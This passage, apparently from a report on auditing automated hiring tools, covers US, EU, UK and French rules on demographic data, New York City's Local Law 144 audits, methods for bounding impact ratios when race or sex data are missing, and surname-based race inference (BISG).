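One part contained the selection standards, which described how to recognise adverse impact and how to show that a test predicts job performance. The other part covered recordkeeping. An employer with 100 or more workers had to keep, for each job, enough data on applicants and selections by race and sex to show whether there was an adverse impact and, if there was, evidence of the test's validity. Smaller employers could keep simpler records. An auditor computes an impact ratio from the applicant and selection data, so the recordkeeping rules matter far more for this purpose than the EEO-1.

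The selection standards and the recordkeeping rules have different legal footings. The EEOC (2026) acknowledges in its regulatory plan that Title VII lets it make binding rules only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting. The selection standards were therefore the agency's interpretation of the statute, and it can withdraw them fairly easily. The recordkeeping rules bind employers, and to change them the EEOC generally has to propose the change, take comments and hold a hearing. This difference probably explains why the agency's 2026 agenda listed two separate projects, which the law firm Seyfarth describes as one to rescind the interpretive portions and another to rescind the recordkeeping provisions. According to another law firm, Ogletree (2026), the recordkeeping project was only at the proposal stage.

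The December vote completed the first project. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* (2026) describes it as rescinding the selection standards, which fits the agenda, though TrustList is a minor website and the text of the final rule is the better authority. Earlier in the year, in a Federal Register notice titled *Agency Information Collection Activities*, the EEOC had asked the White House budget office to extend the Guidelines' recordkeeping requirements for three years "without change". DirectEmployers reported in June that the approval now runs to 2029. This approval only clears the paperwork and would not stop the agency from repealing the recordkeeping rules, but employers should treat them as binding until it does.

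These rules are easily confused with the recordkeeping duties attached to the EEO-1, which the EEOC proposed to end along with the reports. An employer's lawyer who says "the recordkeeping rules are gone" may mean the EEO-1 duties. The auditor should ask which rules the lawyer means and, if the answer is the Guidelines, ask for the Federal Register notice.

Jackson Lewis points out that a general duty to preserve personnel records also remains in force. It covers records an employer already has, such as application forms and scores, and becomes stricter once somebody files a charge. It does not require employers to add questions to their forms.

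Regulations under Executive Order 11246, issued in 1965, also required federal contractors to identify the race and sex of employees and, where possible, of applicants. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the Labor Department removed the regulations through a final rule in August 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). Contractors' older files may therefore contain better race and sex data than their newer ones.

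### The Justice Department's opinion and the liability that remains

On 9 June 2026, before the EEOC voted, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, issued an opinion that the Guidelines were unlawful and unconstitutional. According to the summary by the federal government's personnel office, OPM (2026), the reasoning was that the Guidelines encouraged employers to take race into account in their decisions by threatening them with liability for disparate impact. OPM then removed the Guidelines from the rules for federal hiring, effective 31 July. Agencies must still use job-related selection procedures, as NT Lakis' *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations* (2026) explains, and the effect on private employers is limited.

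One premise of the opinion, which the EEOC quotes, is that "virtually every employment practice has at least some adverse impact on some protected group". If so, every employer is at risk and has a motive to adjust its numbers by race. The premise is true of raw differences, because two groups hardly ever have identical selection rates. But a raw difference is not enough for liability, so the opinion greatly overstates how many practices put an employer at real risk. The pressure on employers that it describes does exist, as the *Ricci* case below shows.

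The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and neither the opinion nor the EEOC's votes can repeal it. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) notes that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce the statute, but an executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. An employer is now much more likely to face a rejected applicant's lawyer than an EEOC investigator, and either would want the same table of selection rates.

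### State rules on data and records

Claims Journal lists California, Illinois and Massachusetts among the states whose reporting requirements the EEOC's rule does not affect. The EEOC cannot repeal a state law, but some of these laws were based on the federal form.

In **California**, private employers with at least 100 workers, at least one of them in the state, report pay every year by race, ethnicity, sex and job category. More usefully for an auditor, the state's employment regulations require employers to record each applicant's race, sex and national origin on a form separate from the application, though applicants can decline to answer. Rules in force since October 2025 also require employers to keep data from automated decision systems, including the systems' outputs, for four years. An employer that follows both rules has nearly everything an audit needs, so California is the best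 place to start when a national employer says it has no data.

**Illinois** collects workforce figures through corporations' annual reports and through an equal pay certificate that larger employers renew every two years. Its legislature wrote both requirements for companies that had to file a federal EEO-1 report. Now that the federal duty is gone, an employer could argue that the state requirements no longer cover anyone, so it should follow the state's current instructions rather than assume it is or isn't covered. Illinois also amended its Human Rights Act, from January 2026, to prohibit employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected class. The amendment gives employers a reason to measure disparities but doesn't require them to send the results to anyone.

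Massachusetts has a simpler version of the same problem. Employers with 100 or more workers in the state that were subject to federal filing have had to send the state a copy of their latest EEO-1 report each February. Without a new federal report, they have nothing new to send. The state can fix this by creating its own form or amending the requirement, and employers should keep their data in the old categories until it does.

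**Colorado** has no comparable workforce report. Its 2024 AI law would have required companies to assess the risk of discrimination in tools used for employment decisions. The legislature delayed that law, then replaced it in 2026 with a narrower one due to take effect in January 2027. The new law relies on notices, explanations of adverse decisions and human review, so it is unlikely to produce impact ratios.

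### Ethnic origin and gender under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts data on race more tightly than data on gender. Article 9 prohibits processing special category data, which include racial or ethnic origin, unless one of ten exceptions applies. Gender is not special category data, but it is still personal data, so an employer needs a legal basis for recording it, must tell people why, and should keep no more than it needs. Most employers already hold it for payroll or pensions, but they have to check that an audit is compatible with that original purpose. In practice, an auditor in the EU can usually measure a gender disparity but often cannot measure an ethnic one.

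The exceptions for ethnic origin are narrower than they appear. One is explicit consent, but European regulators doubt that consent is free when an employer asks for it. Consent is more likely to be valid if the survey is optional, somebody outside the company runs it, and refusal has no consequences. The exceptions for employment law duties, substantial public interest and statistics generally require an EU or national law that authorises the processing, and many member states have no such law for equality audits in private companies.

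Article 9 of the GDPR still applies when an auditor infers ethnicity instead of asking for it. In 2022, in a case about Lithuanian officials' declarations of interests, the EU's Court of Justice held that the article also covers data that indirectly reveal a sensitive fact, such as the name of an official's spouse, which can reveal sexual orientation. A surname in a contact list does not become special category data merely because it hints at someone's origin, but an auditor who runs it through a model to assign an ethnicity is processing data about ethnic origin, even if the guess is wrong.

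An employer can pass data to an auditor under a contract that makes the auditor a processor, meaning someone who handles the data only on the employer's instructions. If no legal exception lets the employer compute selection rates by ethnicity itself, it cannot hire an auditor to do so. The GDPR does not cover counts that identify nobody, so it is often simplest for the employer to calculate the totals and give those to the auditor.

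No general EU rule requires employers to record ethnicity. The first gender pay gap reports under the Pay Transparency Directive are due in June 2027, starting with employers of at least 150 workers. These reports cover pay but not who applied or whom a tool rejected.

### The AI Act's permission for bias detection

The EU legislated for the missing exception in the AI Act of 2024. Article 10(5) allows special category data to be processed in order to detect and correct bias, and a recital links this to the GDPR's exception for substantial public interest. Suppose a vendor wants to know whether its résumé screener disadvantages applicants of Moroccan origin in the Netherlands. Under the Act as passed in 2024, it would have to go through these steps:

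1. Confirm that the system is high-risk. The Act's list includes tools that filter applications, evaluate candidates, monitor performance, or affect promotion and dismissal, so the screener qualifies.
2. Confirm that the vendor is the provider, roughly the company that developed the tool and put it on the market. An employer that merely uses the tool does not have this permission.
3. Show that the processing is strictly necessary and that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
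4. Restrict reuse of the data, apply up-to-date security measures such as replacing names with codes, and control and document who has access.
5. Keep the data from other parties, who may neither receive them nor have access to them.
6. Delete the data once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
7. Record why the processing was necessary and why other data would not have been enough.

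The ordinary GDPR duties apply as well.

The third step is difficult but possible. The vendor could test the screener with constructed applicants, and it should expect a regulator to ask why that test was not enough. A good answer is that the test shows whether a Moroccan name lowers the score, but not whether a neutral criterion, such as an unbroken employment record, excludes real applicants of Moroccan origin more often than others. To measure that, the vendor needs to know which real applicants are of Moroccan origin.

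The second and fifth steps cause more trouble. The vendor has the permission, but the employer is in contact with the applicants and is more likely to have their answers. If the employer has no lawful way to collect ethnicity, the vendor has nothing to process. It is also unclear whether the ban on access by other parties covers an outside auditor. One reading is that a processor acting for the vendor is not another party, because the GDPR excludes processors from its definition of a third party. However, the AI Act says "other parties" and does not define the term. It is safer for the auditor to write the calculation, have the vendor run it on its own system, and take away only the totals.

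The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, addresses part of this problem. It moves the permission into a new article and extends it to companies that use AI systems and to systems that are not high-risk. The Commission also wanted to relax "strictly necessary" to "necessary", but negotiators for the Parliament and the Council kept the stricter test in the provisional agreement they reached in May 2026.

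The negotiators also agreed to postpone the high-risk duties for employment tools from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The original permission is among the high-risk requirements, so a simple postponement would have delayed it too, but a separate article avoids that. An employer that wants to rely on the wider permission should use the amended Act in the EU's Official Journal, because summaries of the proposal and of the agreement differ on the relevant wording.

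### Equality monitoring in the United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR's structure after leaving the EU but, unlike most member states, has a specific condition for equality monitoring, in Schedule 1 to the Data Protection Act 2018. An organisation may process data on racial or ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation without consent if it needs them to review whether groups of people receive equal opportunity or treatment, with a view to promoting or maintaining that equality. An audit of selection rates fits this purpose closely.

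The organisation must not use the data to make decisions about the individuals concerned or cause anyone substantial damage or distress, and it must stop processing a person's data within a reasonable period if that person objects in writing. It also needs a short policy document explaining how it complies. An employer may, for example, calculate that its tool advanced 20% of white applicants and 14% of Black applicants, but this condition does not let it look up an applicant's ethnicity when choosing whom to interview.

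The same condition can cover inferred ethnicity, but the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, has found that recruitment tools' guesses from names were too inaccurate for monitoring bias. An auditor can work as the employer's processor, as in the EU.

Employers in Great Britain have no general duty to record ethnicity, though those with 250 or more employees must publish their gender pay gap. In Northern Ireland, employers with more than ten employees must monitor the sex and community background (Protestant or Catholic) of their staff and applicants. Employers there have had to monitor community background for decades, which suggests that employers can manage records as sensitive as religion when the law requires them.

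### France's restriction on ethnic statistics

National law can differ widely within the EU. In France, the Constitutional Council struck down a provision in 2007 that would have made it easier for researchers to collect ethnic data. The Council held that studies of diversity and discrimination may use objective data but may not be based on ethnic origin or race, because the constitution guarantees equality before the law without distinction of origin or race.

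In practice, auditors in France use proxies for race such as nationality, place of birth and sometimes the parents' place of birth, usually collected in anonymous surveys. These proxies miss many of the people who face discrimination. For example, they can't distinguish a Black applicant whose parents and grandparents were all born in France from a white applicant with the same family history. The rules on gender are different, since France has required employers with at least 50 employees to publish an annual score for equality between women and men. A multinational could therefore lawfully audit for both gender and race in its London office, but only for gender in Paris.

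### Measuring a disparity and changing the model

How an employer acts on an audit's results raises a different legal risk than the measurement itself. The leading US case is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009).

In 2003, the city of New Haven gave written and oral exams for promotion in its fire department. On the lieutenant exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed (58%), as did 6 of 19 Black candidates (32%), an impact ratio of 0.54. All ten candidates eligible for immediate promotion were white. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate impact suit, and seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued.

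The Supreme Court ruled five to four for the firefighters, holding that the city had engaged in disparate treatment by discarding the results because of the candidates' race. An employer may do so only if it has a strong basis in evidence for believing that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. An impact ratio of 0.54 was not enough, and the Court found no strong evidence that the examinations were unrelated to the job or that the city had refused an equally valid, less harmful alternative.

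Under the ruling, calculating the ratio is not risky, because it doesn't change how anyone is treated, but acting on the result can be. Suppose an audit finds that a résumé screener advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The employer could lower the pass mark for women until the rates match, but Title VII has expressly banned different cutoffs and other adjustments to test scores based on race or sex since 1991. The employer could also cancel the round and start again because too few women passed, as New Haven did over a racial disparity. Or it could find that the screener rewards unbroken employment, establish that this does not predict performance, and drop the criterion for everyone in the next version. This last option is by far the safest because it applies to future applicants, treats them all alike, and would be justified even without the disparity.

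When several models are equally accurate, choosing the one with the smallest disparity is harder to classify. The majority in *Ricci* said an employer may consider, before it gives a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity, and choosing a model before release looks like that kind of design. But the choice depends on race or sex, and Lucas told NPR that using demographic data becomes unlawful if the data motivate a decision "in whole or in part". Courts have not settled the point for algorithms. An employer making this choice should have evidence that the chosen model predicts performance at least as well as the alternatives, and should choose before anyone's application depends on it.

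The risk has grown since 2024. In *Duvall v. Novant Health*, a federal appeals court held that a jury could reasonably find that a hospital company had fired a white male executive because of his race or sex, during a campaign to put more women and Black people in leadership. In June 2026, the EEOC withdrew its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action. DirectEmployers (2026) warns that employers can no longer defend new actions by saying they relied on those guidelines in good faith. *Weber* and *Johnson*, the Supreme Court decisions that allow some voluntary plans, still stand, according to J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026).

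An employer is still at legal risk if it doesn't check for disparate impact. A plaintiff's expert can compute the same selection rates from the employer's records, and an employer that never looked will have no evidence that the criterion is job-related. But finding a disparity and ignoring it may be worse than not looking, because the plaintiff can obtain the finding, unless it is legally privileged, and use it to argue that the employer knew of the problem. The employer should therefore decide with its lawyers, before computing the rates, who will receive the result and what further evidence would justify changing the tool.

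## Asking people for their gender and race, and bounding what the answers leave out

The simplest way to fill a blank gender or race field is to ask the person. Some people won't reply, so the auditor has to work out how far their missing answers could change the audit's result.

### Running a voluntary survey

The best time to ask is on the application form, before the tool has scored anyone. If the employer asks after the decision, the answers will over-represent people the tool selected, because rejected applicants have less reason to help. For promotion and training tools, an employer can ask at hiring and let staff update their answers each year.

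The employer should explain on the form why it is asking and who will see the answers. The notice might read: "We use this information to check whether our hiring software disadvantages any group. Answering is optional, and nobody who decides on your application will see your answer." The employer must keep that promise, even if a manager later wants the data for something else.

The form can offer more detailed categories than the audit uses, but they have to fit into the audit's categories when grouped. If applicants may tick several races, the employer can store each answer as given and group the answers afterwards. Someone who ticks both Black and white goes under "two or more races" in a New York audit, and a supplementary table can also count that person among all Black applicants. The New York tables have only male and female columns, so the auditor should count people who describe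 their gender another way separately from people who gave no answer. The file also needs different codes for "prefer not to say", a skipped question and a form without the question.

The answers belong in a separate table, linked to the application only by a number. Bogen also recommends putting a separate team in charge of them and letting people correct or delete their answers. Separation protects privacy and also helps guard against discrimination. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) cites behavioural research in which equal opportunity statements encouraged minority applicants to reveal their background, and biased recruiters then used it against them.

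### How many people answer

Only 48% of the pymetrics applicants had a recorded gender and 40% a recorded race, though many of the others may never have seen the questions. The shares are lower in Eightfold AI's *Our bias audit results, published in full* (2026), which covers a widely used tool that scores how well candidates match a job. Gender is known for 24% of its records (about 23.8 million known and 75.0 million unknown) and race for 15% (about 15.4 million known and 85.6 million unknown).

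People with unknown gender may also score lower on this tool. The audit counts how many candidates reach the median score of the full population, and 62.8% of the women and 60.5% of the men did so. About half of the full population should reach the median, so if more than 60% of the candidates with known gender do, fewer than half of the others should. But the tool scores in half-star steps, and many candidates tied at the median could push every group's rate above 50%. Eightfold AI could settle this by publishing the rate for the unknown group.

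There are other reasons, including fear of discrimination, to expect people who answer to differ from those who don't. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the literature on collecting such data and concluded that the people whose gender or race was unknown were unlikely to have the same demographic make-up as those for whom it was known.

### What Local Law 144 requires

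New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer may not use a covered tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

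DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires the audit to report selection rates (or, for scores, the share above the median) and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The comparison group is always the one with the highest rate. The summary must also state how many people the tool assessed whose sex or race is unknown, but it need not state how many of them the tool selected.

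The auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must then justify the omission and still give the category's size and selection rate, so a reader can calculate the ratio. In DCWP's example table for an imaginary résumé screener, the only ratio below 0.8 is 0.789, for Native American women. An auditor could omit it because these women are less than 1% of the applicants. The ratio is a weak warning, though, since the tool selected 7 of the 17 women and selecting one more would have raised it to about 0.90.

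In the same example, sex or race is unknown for 250 people, about 9% of everyone assessed. That is a far smaller share than in Eightfold AI's audit, and the employer has few ways to reduce it. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of official answers to common questions, forbids auditors to impute or infer demographic data. If an employer has too little data of its own, the audit can use other employers' data or test data. The document also calls the required calculations a minimum and lets auditors explain the data further, so an auditor can publish bounds for the unknowns next to the required table.

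The law sets no pass mark and requires no action after a bad result, although anti-discrimination law still applies. When Eightfold AI reports that its tool "passed", it is using its auditor's criteria.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues searched for every audit published under the law between July 2023 and early November 2024. DCWP keeps no central collection, so the search took hundreds of hours. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit.

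In 83% of the audits, race or sex data were missing for some of the people assessed, and in several audits they were missing for more than half. One auditor issued "pass" verdicts even when data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor gave a failing verdict.

At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This does not mean that half the tools discriminate, because an audit can contain more than 20 ratios, each measured against the highest rate in its table, and some of the groups are very small. When the researchers treated each breakdown separately, such as all the race ratios for one tool, 23% had a ratio below 0.8. None of the breakdowns with a low ratio were by sex alone. In 41% of them, the low ratio was for a non-white group compared with white applicants, and the rest showed no clear pattern.

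The researchers then asked how far the missing data could move the ratios. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8, or 28% if the unknown group had the same mix of races and sexes as the known group. The lower figure still assumes the least favourable decisions for the unknown people, because only their mix of races and sexes is assumed to match the known group's. Both percentages show how often an audit with a reassuring result has not ruled out a disparate impact. They don't estimate how many tools have one.

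### Null compliance and weak enforcement

The published audits are probably not typical of the tools in use. In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in New York, 14 had posted an audit. Most of the companies in the sample hire Cornell graduates, so it covers professional jobs better than others.

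The missing reports do not prove that employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law covers its use. Of the 26 employers that replied to a follow-up question, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is violating the law or is exempt.

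Employers also have a reason to keep bad results private. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the researchers suspect that employers post favourable audits and withhold the others because a published disparity could attract a lawsuit. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, which Wright and colleagues put at $547,500 a year in theory, but a discrimination case can cost much more.

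Enforcement has done little to change that calculation. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of DCWP's work up to June 2025 that called the agency's enforcement system "ineffective". The city's 311 hotline misrouted 75% of the reviewers' test calls about these tools, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had received only two complaints, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026). When the agency checked the published audits of 32 companies, it found one problem, whereas the Comptroller found at least 17 potential violations.

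Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. DCWP refused to study why complaints were so rare, look for violations without waiting for complaints, or fully investigate the 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which conducts these audits and so gains business from stricter enforcement, but they describe DCWP's refusals and promises equally plainly.

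The requirements appear unchanged in 2026. In July, the city's page on the rule, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, still showed the 2023 text. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) only orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees. A bill introduced in May would create an AI oversight office inside DCWP. The agency has a more combative commissioner, Samuel Levine, who has emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to expect more aggressive DCWP enforcement in general.

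The city's rule defines its race and sex categories as the ones that employers must report on the federal EEO-1 form. That report has ended, so the definition now refers to a requirement that no longer exists. Until the city amends the definition, auditors should keep using the old EEO-1 categories.

### Calculating the bounds

Suppose a group has $a$ people with recorded membership, the tool selected $s$ of them, and membership is unknown for $x$ other people. The lowest possible selection rate comes from assuming that all the unknown people belong to this group and that the tool rejected every one of them. For the highest rate, the auditor assumes that they all belong to it and that the tool selected them all. Gerchick and colleagues therefore use these bounds:

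$$\frac{s}{a+x} \;\le\; \text{selection rate} \;\le\; \frac{s+x}{a+x}$$

If a tool selected 150 of 300 people in group A and 90 of 200 in group B, with another 100 people whose group is unknown, the reported rates are 0.50 and 0.45, and the impact ratio for B is 0.90. If all the unknowns belong to B, its rate could be anywhere from 90 / 300 = 0.30, if none of them were selected, to 190 / 300 = 0.63, if all of them were. Dividing by A's rate of 0.50 gives a ratio between 0.60 and 1.27.

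At the top of that range, the disparity would be against A. B's rate would be 1.27 times A's, so A's would be 0.79 times B's, which fails the four-fifths rule. The published table is therefore compatible with adverse impact against either group.

With A's rate held fixed, the lower bound equals the reported ratio multiplied by $a/(a+x)$. A group with a reported ratio of 1.0 can fall below 0.8 once the unknowns exceed a quarter of its known members. If the reported ratio is 0.90, the threshold is 12.5%, or 25 people for group B. So for a very small group, even a few unknowns make the ratio almost meaningless.

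Holding A's rate fixed is a simplification. With only two groups, anyone whose group is unknown and who is not in B must be in A, and adding people to A changes its rate too. Assigning some of the rejected people in the unknown group to A lowers A's rate and raises the ratio for B. If both rates can change, the range becomes 0.60 to 1.31.

The tool scored the unknown people like everyone else, so whoever holds its output knows how many of them it selected. Suppose it selected 40 of the 100. The ratio for B is lowest if all 40 belong to A and all 60 rejected people belong to B:

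$$\frac{90/260}{190/340} \approx 0.62$$

It is highest if the 40 selected people belong to B and the 60 rejected ones to A:

$$\frac{130/240}{150/360} = 1.30$$

Knowing the tool's decisions barely narrows the range in this case, because among the people whose group is unknown, the tool could still have selected everyone from one group and nobody from the other. Knowing what share of these people belong to each group helps more at the lower end of the range.

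| Assumption about the 100 unknowns | Lowest ratio for B | Highest ratio for B |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published table | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| All in B, decisions unknown, A's rate fixed | 0.60 | 1.27 |
| In either group, decisions unknown | 0.60 | 1.31 |
| In either group, 40 selected | 0.62 | 1.30 |
| 60 in A and 40 in B, 40 selected | 0.71 | 1.30 |

A vendor can fairly object that nobody expects a tool to treat the unknown people so differently from everyone else. Gerchick and colleagues agree that their worst case is unlikely, and chose it because it required the fewest assumptions. The auditor can respond by calculating how different the unknown people would have to be to change the conclusion. If 60 of them belong to A and 40 to B, the ratio falls below 0.8 only if the tool selected at least 33 of the 60 in A and at most 7 of the 40 in B. B's selection rate among the unknowns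 would then be about a third of A's, compared with nine tenths among the known. Readers can judge whether that is plausible more easily than they can interpret a range from 0.62 to 1.30.

Gerchick and colleagues also recommend publishing the selection rate for people who did not answer. Here it is 40%, compared with 48% for everyone else. The bounds don't account for chance variation, which the auditor must still test for separately.

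### When the missing answers distort the ratio

Whether an auditor can defend a single adjusted figure instead of a range depends on why the answers are missing. Data are missing completely at random if the blanks have nothing to do with the people concerned, as when a server fault deletes every tenth answer. "Missing at random" is a confusing name for a weaker condition, in which the blanks may depend on recorded information, such as the job or the tool's decision, but on nothing else. Data are missing not at random if the blanks depend on the missing answer itself, even among people whose records otherwise look the same.

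An impact ratio depends less on how many people in each group decline to answer than on whether those who decline were selected at a different rate from the rest of their group. Suppose the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.8. If 90% of men and 50% of women state their gender, whether or not they were selected, the file shows 45 of 90 men and 20 of 50 women selected, and the ratio is still 0.8. The ratio is correct even though the data are missing not at random, meaning here that whether people state their gender depends on their gender.

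The ratio is distorted when selected and rejected applicants answer at different rates. Suppose 90% of selected applicants state their gender but only 60% of rejected ones do, with no difference between men and women in either group. The observed ratio becomes 0.83, so a tool right at the four-fifths threshold appears to be above it. The auditor can correct this by reweighting, which means counting each respondent as more than one person to represent similar people who did not answer. Counting each selected respondent as 1 / 0.9 people and each rejected respondent as 1 / 0.6 restores the true ratio.

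The same correction fails if rejected women are less willing to answer than rejected men. The table compares the two situations. In both, 81 of the 90 selected applicants and 66 of the 110 rejected ones stated their gender, so the auditor cannot tell from the response rates that the correction has failed.

| | Men selected | Men rejected | Women selected | Women rejected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
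| All applicants | 50 | 50 | 40 | 60 | 0.80 |
| Rejected men and women answer equally often | 45 | 30 | 36 | 36 | 0.83 |
| The same, after reweighting | 50 | 50 | 40 | 60 | 0.80 |
| Rejected women answer less often | 45 | 40 | 36 | 26 | 1.10 |
| The same, after reweighting | 50 | 66.7 | 40 | 43.3 | 1.12 |

In the last two rows, a tool that disadvantages women appears to favour them, and reweighting makes the error slightly worse. Only outside information could reveal the problem, such as a reliable count showing that women were half the applicants when they are 42% of respondents in the file.

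Reweighting is therefore most defensible when the blanks have an administrative cause. If an employer left the question off its warehouse form from January to June and included it from July, applicants' choices did not create the gap. The later answers can stand in for the missing ones if the tool, the job and the kind of people applying stayed the same. Reweighting is hard to defend when most of the blanks are refusals and nobody knows why people refused.

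Imputation relies on a similar assumption. It fills each blank with a plausible group, usually from a model of the people who answered. The auditor should repeat it many times with different random draws, because a single filled-in file makes the guesses look like recorded facts. The model must also take the tool's decision into account. In the earlier example, suppose an auditor ignores the decisions and randomly labels 60 of the 100 unknowns as A and 40 as B. On average, the tool will have selected 40% of each group, and the overall ratio will rise from 0.90 to 0.91. That effect is small, but with three unknown people for every known one, as in Eightfold AI's audit, random labels would hide most of a real disparity.

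Neither adjustment should replace the figures that Local Law 144 requires. DCWP expressly rules out imputed data, and its guidance does not mention weights. The safest course is to publish the unadjusted ratios and keep any adjusted estimate in a separate analysis that states its assumptions.

### Following up the people who did not answer

A follow-up survey narrows the range because the auditor has to make assumptions about fewer people. Suppose the auditor contacts the 100 unknown people in the example and 70 reply. Of these, 40 belong to A, and the tool selected 20 of them. The other 30 belong to B, and it selected 8. The tool has now selected 170 of 340 people in A and 98 of 230 in B, so B's selection rate is 0.85 times A's. Of the 30 people still unknown, the tool selected 12. Assigning these 30 to groups in the least and most favourable ways gives a range of 0.76 to 0.96, compared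 with 0.62 to 1.30 before the survey.

That is a large improvement. The tool selected B at a lower rate than A in this pool, no matter how the remaining people divide between the groups. The data still don't show whether the ratio is below 0.8, and chance could explain the gap.

The follow-up comes after the decision, so it risks the distortion that asking on the application form avoids. Rejected applicants will reply less often, so the auditor should sample selected and rejected people separately and report the response rate for each group. It may help if an outside auditor sends the request and promises that the employer will see only totals. If someone explicitly declined the first time, the auditor should explain clearly why they are being asked again, and send no reminders after a second refusal.

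A large vendor cannot contact tens of millions of people, but it could draw a random sample of a few thousand from the unknown group and work to get nearly all of them to answer. If 1,000 women in that sample replied, the auditor would know the selection rate for women in the unknown group to within about three percentage points. A mass email to 75 million people that brought in a million replies could be much less informative, because the people who replied might again differ from those who did not.

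## Inferring gender and race from names and addresses

An auditor cannot always ask applicants for their race and gender, because many past applicants cannot be reached and a vendor's contract may forbid the vendor from contacting them. In the United States, the usual alternative is to estimate race from a person's surname and address, and gender from their first name.

Health researchers developed the standard method for inferring race, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Lending regulators adopted it because US law generally bars lenders from recording a borrower's race except on mortgages. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) recounts the controversy that followed the 2013 Ally Bank case and similar actions over car loans, when critics doubted that such estimates could support penalties. An employer that relies on BISG is likely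 to face the same objection.

### How BISG combines a surname with a place

BISG starts from a US Census Bureau table that gives, for each common surname, the share of its bearers in each racial group. It then adjusts those shares for where the person lives:

$$P(\text{race} \mid \text{surname, place}) \propto P(\text{race} \mid \text{surname}) \times P(\text{place} \mid \text{race})$$

The last term is the share of a group's population that lives in the place, which may be a city block or a zip code. The sign ∝ means the auditor must still divide each product by the sum of the products for all groups, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

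Suppose 30% of the people with an applicant's surname are Black, 60% are white and 10% belong to other groups. Suppose also that, compared with a white person, a Black person is four times as likely to live in the applicant's neighbourhood and a person from another group is twice as likely.

| | Black | White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability given the surname | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Relative likelihood of living in this place | 4 | 1 | 2 |
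| Product | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Product divided by the total, 2.0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

An auditor can easily make the mistake of multiplying by the neighbourhood's racial make-up instead. If the country is 12% Black, 58% white and 30% other, this neighbourhood is about 29% Black, 35% white and 36% other. Using those shares in the second row would cut the applicant's probability of being Black from 0.60 to 0.26. The surname table already reflects that the country has far more white than Black people, and multiplying by the neighbourhood's make-up counts this twice. An auditor who has only the make-up can first divide each group's share by its national share.

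The formula assumes that surname and place are independent within a racial group. For example, it assumes that an Asian American's surname gives no clue to where they live. But relatives with the same surname often live near each other. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) adds that Chinese, Korean, Japanese and Vietnamese Americans have different surnames and tend to live in different places, although the Census counts them all as Asian.

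### Adding first names and estimating gender

An extension called BIFSG also multiplies by the share of each racial group that has the person's first name. If the applicant's first name is three times as common among Black people as among everyone else, the products become 3.6, 0.6 and 0.2, and the probability of being Black rises to 0.82. The Census Bureau published its first table of first names by race in April 2026, which makes this version much easier to use. BIFSG also assumes that, within each racial group, first names are independent of surnames and places.

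Gender is simpler to estimate. If 9,700 of the 10,000 people on record with a first name are female, anyone with that name has a 0.97 probability of being a woman. Bogen reports that financial institutions often estimate gender this way using Social Security Administration statistics, and that LinkedIn infers the gender of all its users, mainly for personalisation and advertising.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the name table matches the applicants. Andrea is usually a woman's name in the United States and a man's name in Italy, so a US table will usually count Italian men named Andrea as women. Chinese names are harder to classify when spelled in Latin letters, because the spelling omits the characters, which often indicate gender. Name tables also include only two sexes, so the method misclassifies every non-binary person.

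### Photographs and language models

Photographs contain information that names lack, and researchers have combined them with BISG to estimate the race of elected officials. But appearance does not reliably show how people identify. Bogen cites healthcare research in which classifications based on visual observation differed from patients' own answers in up to 66% of cases.

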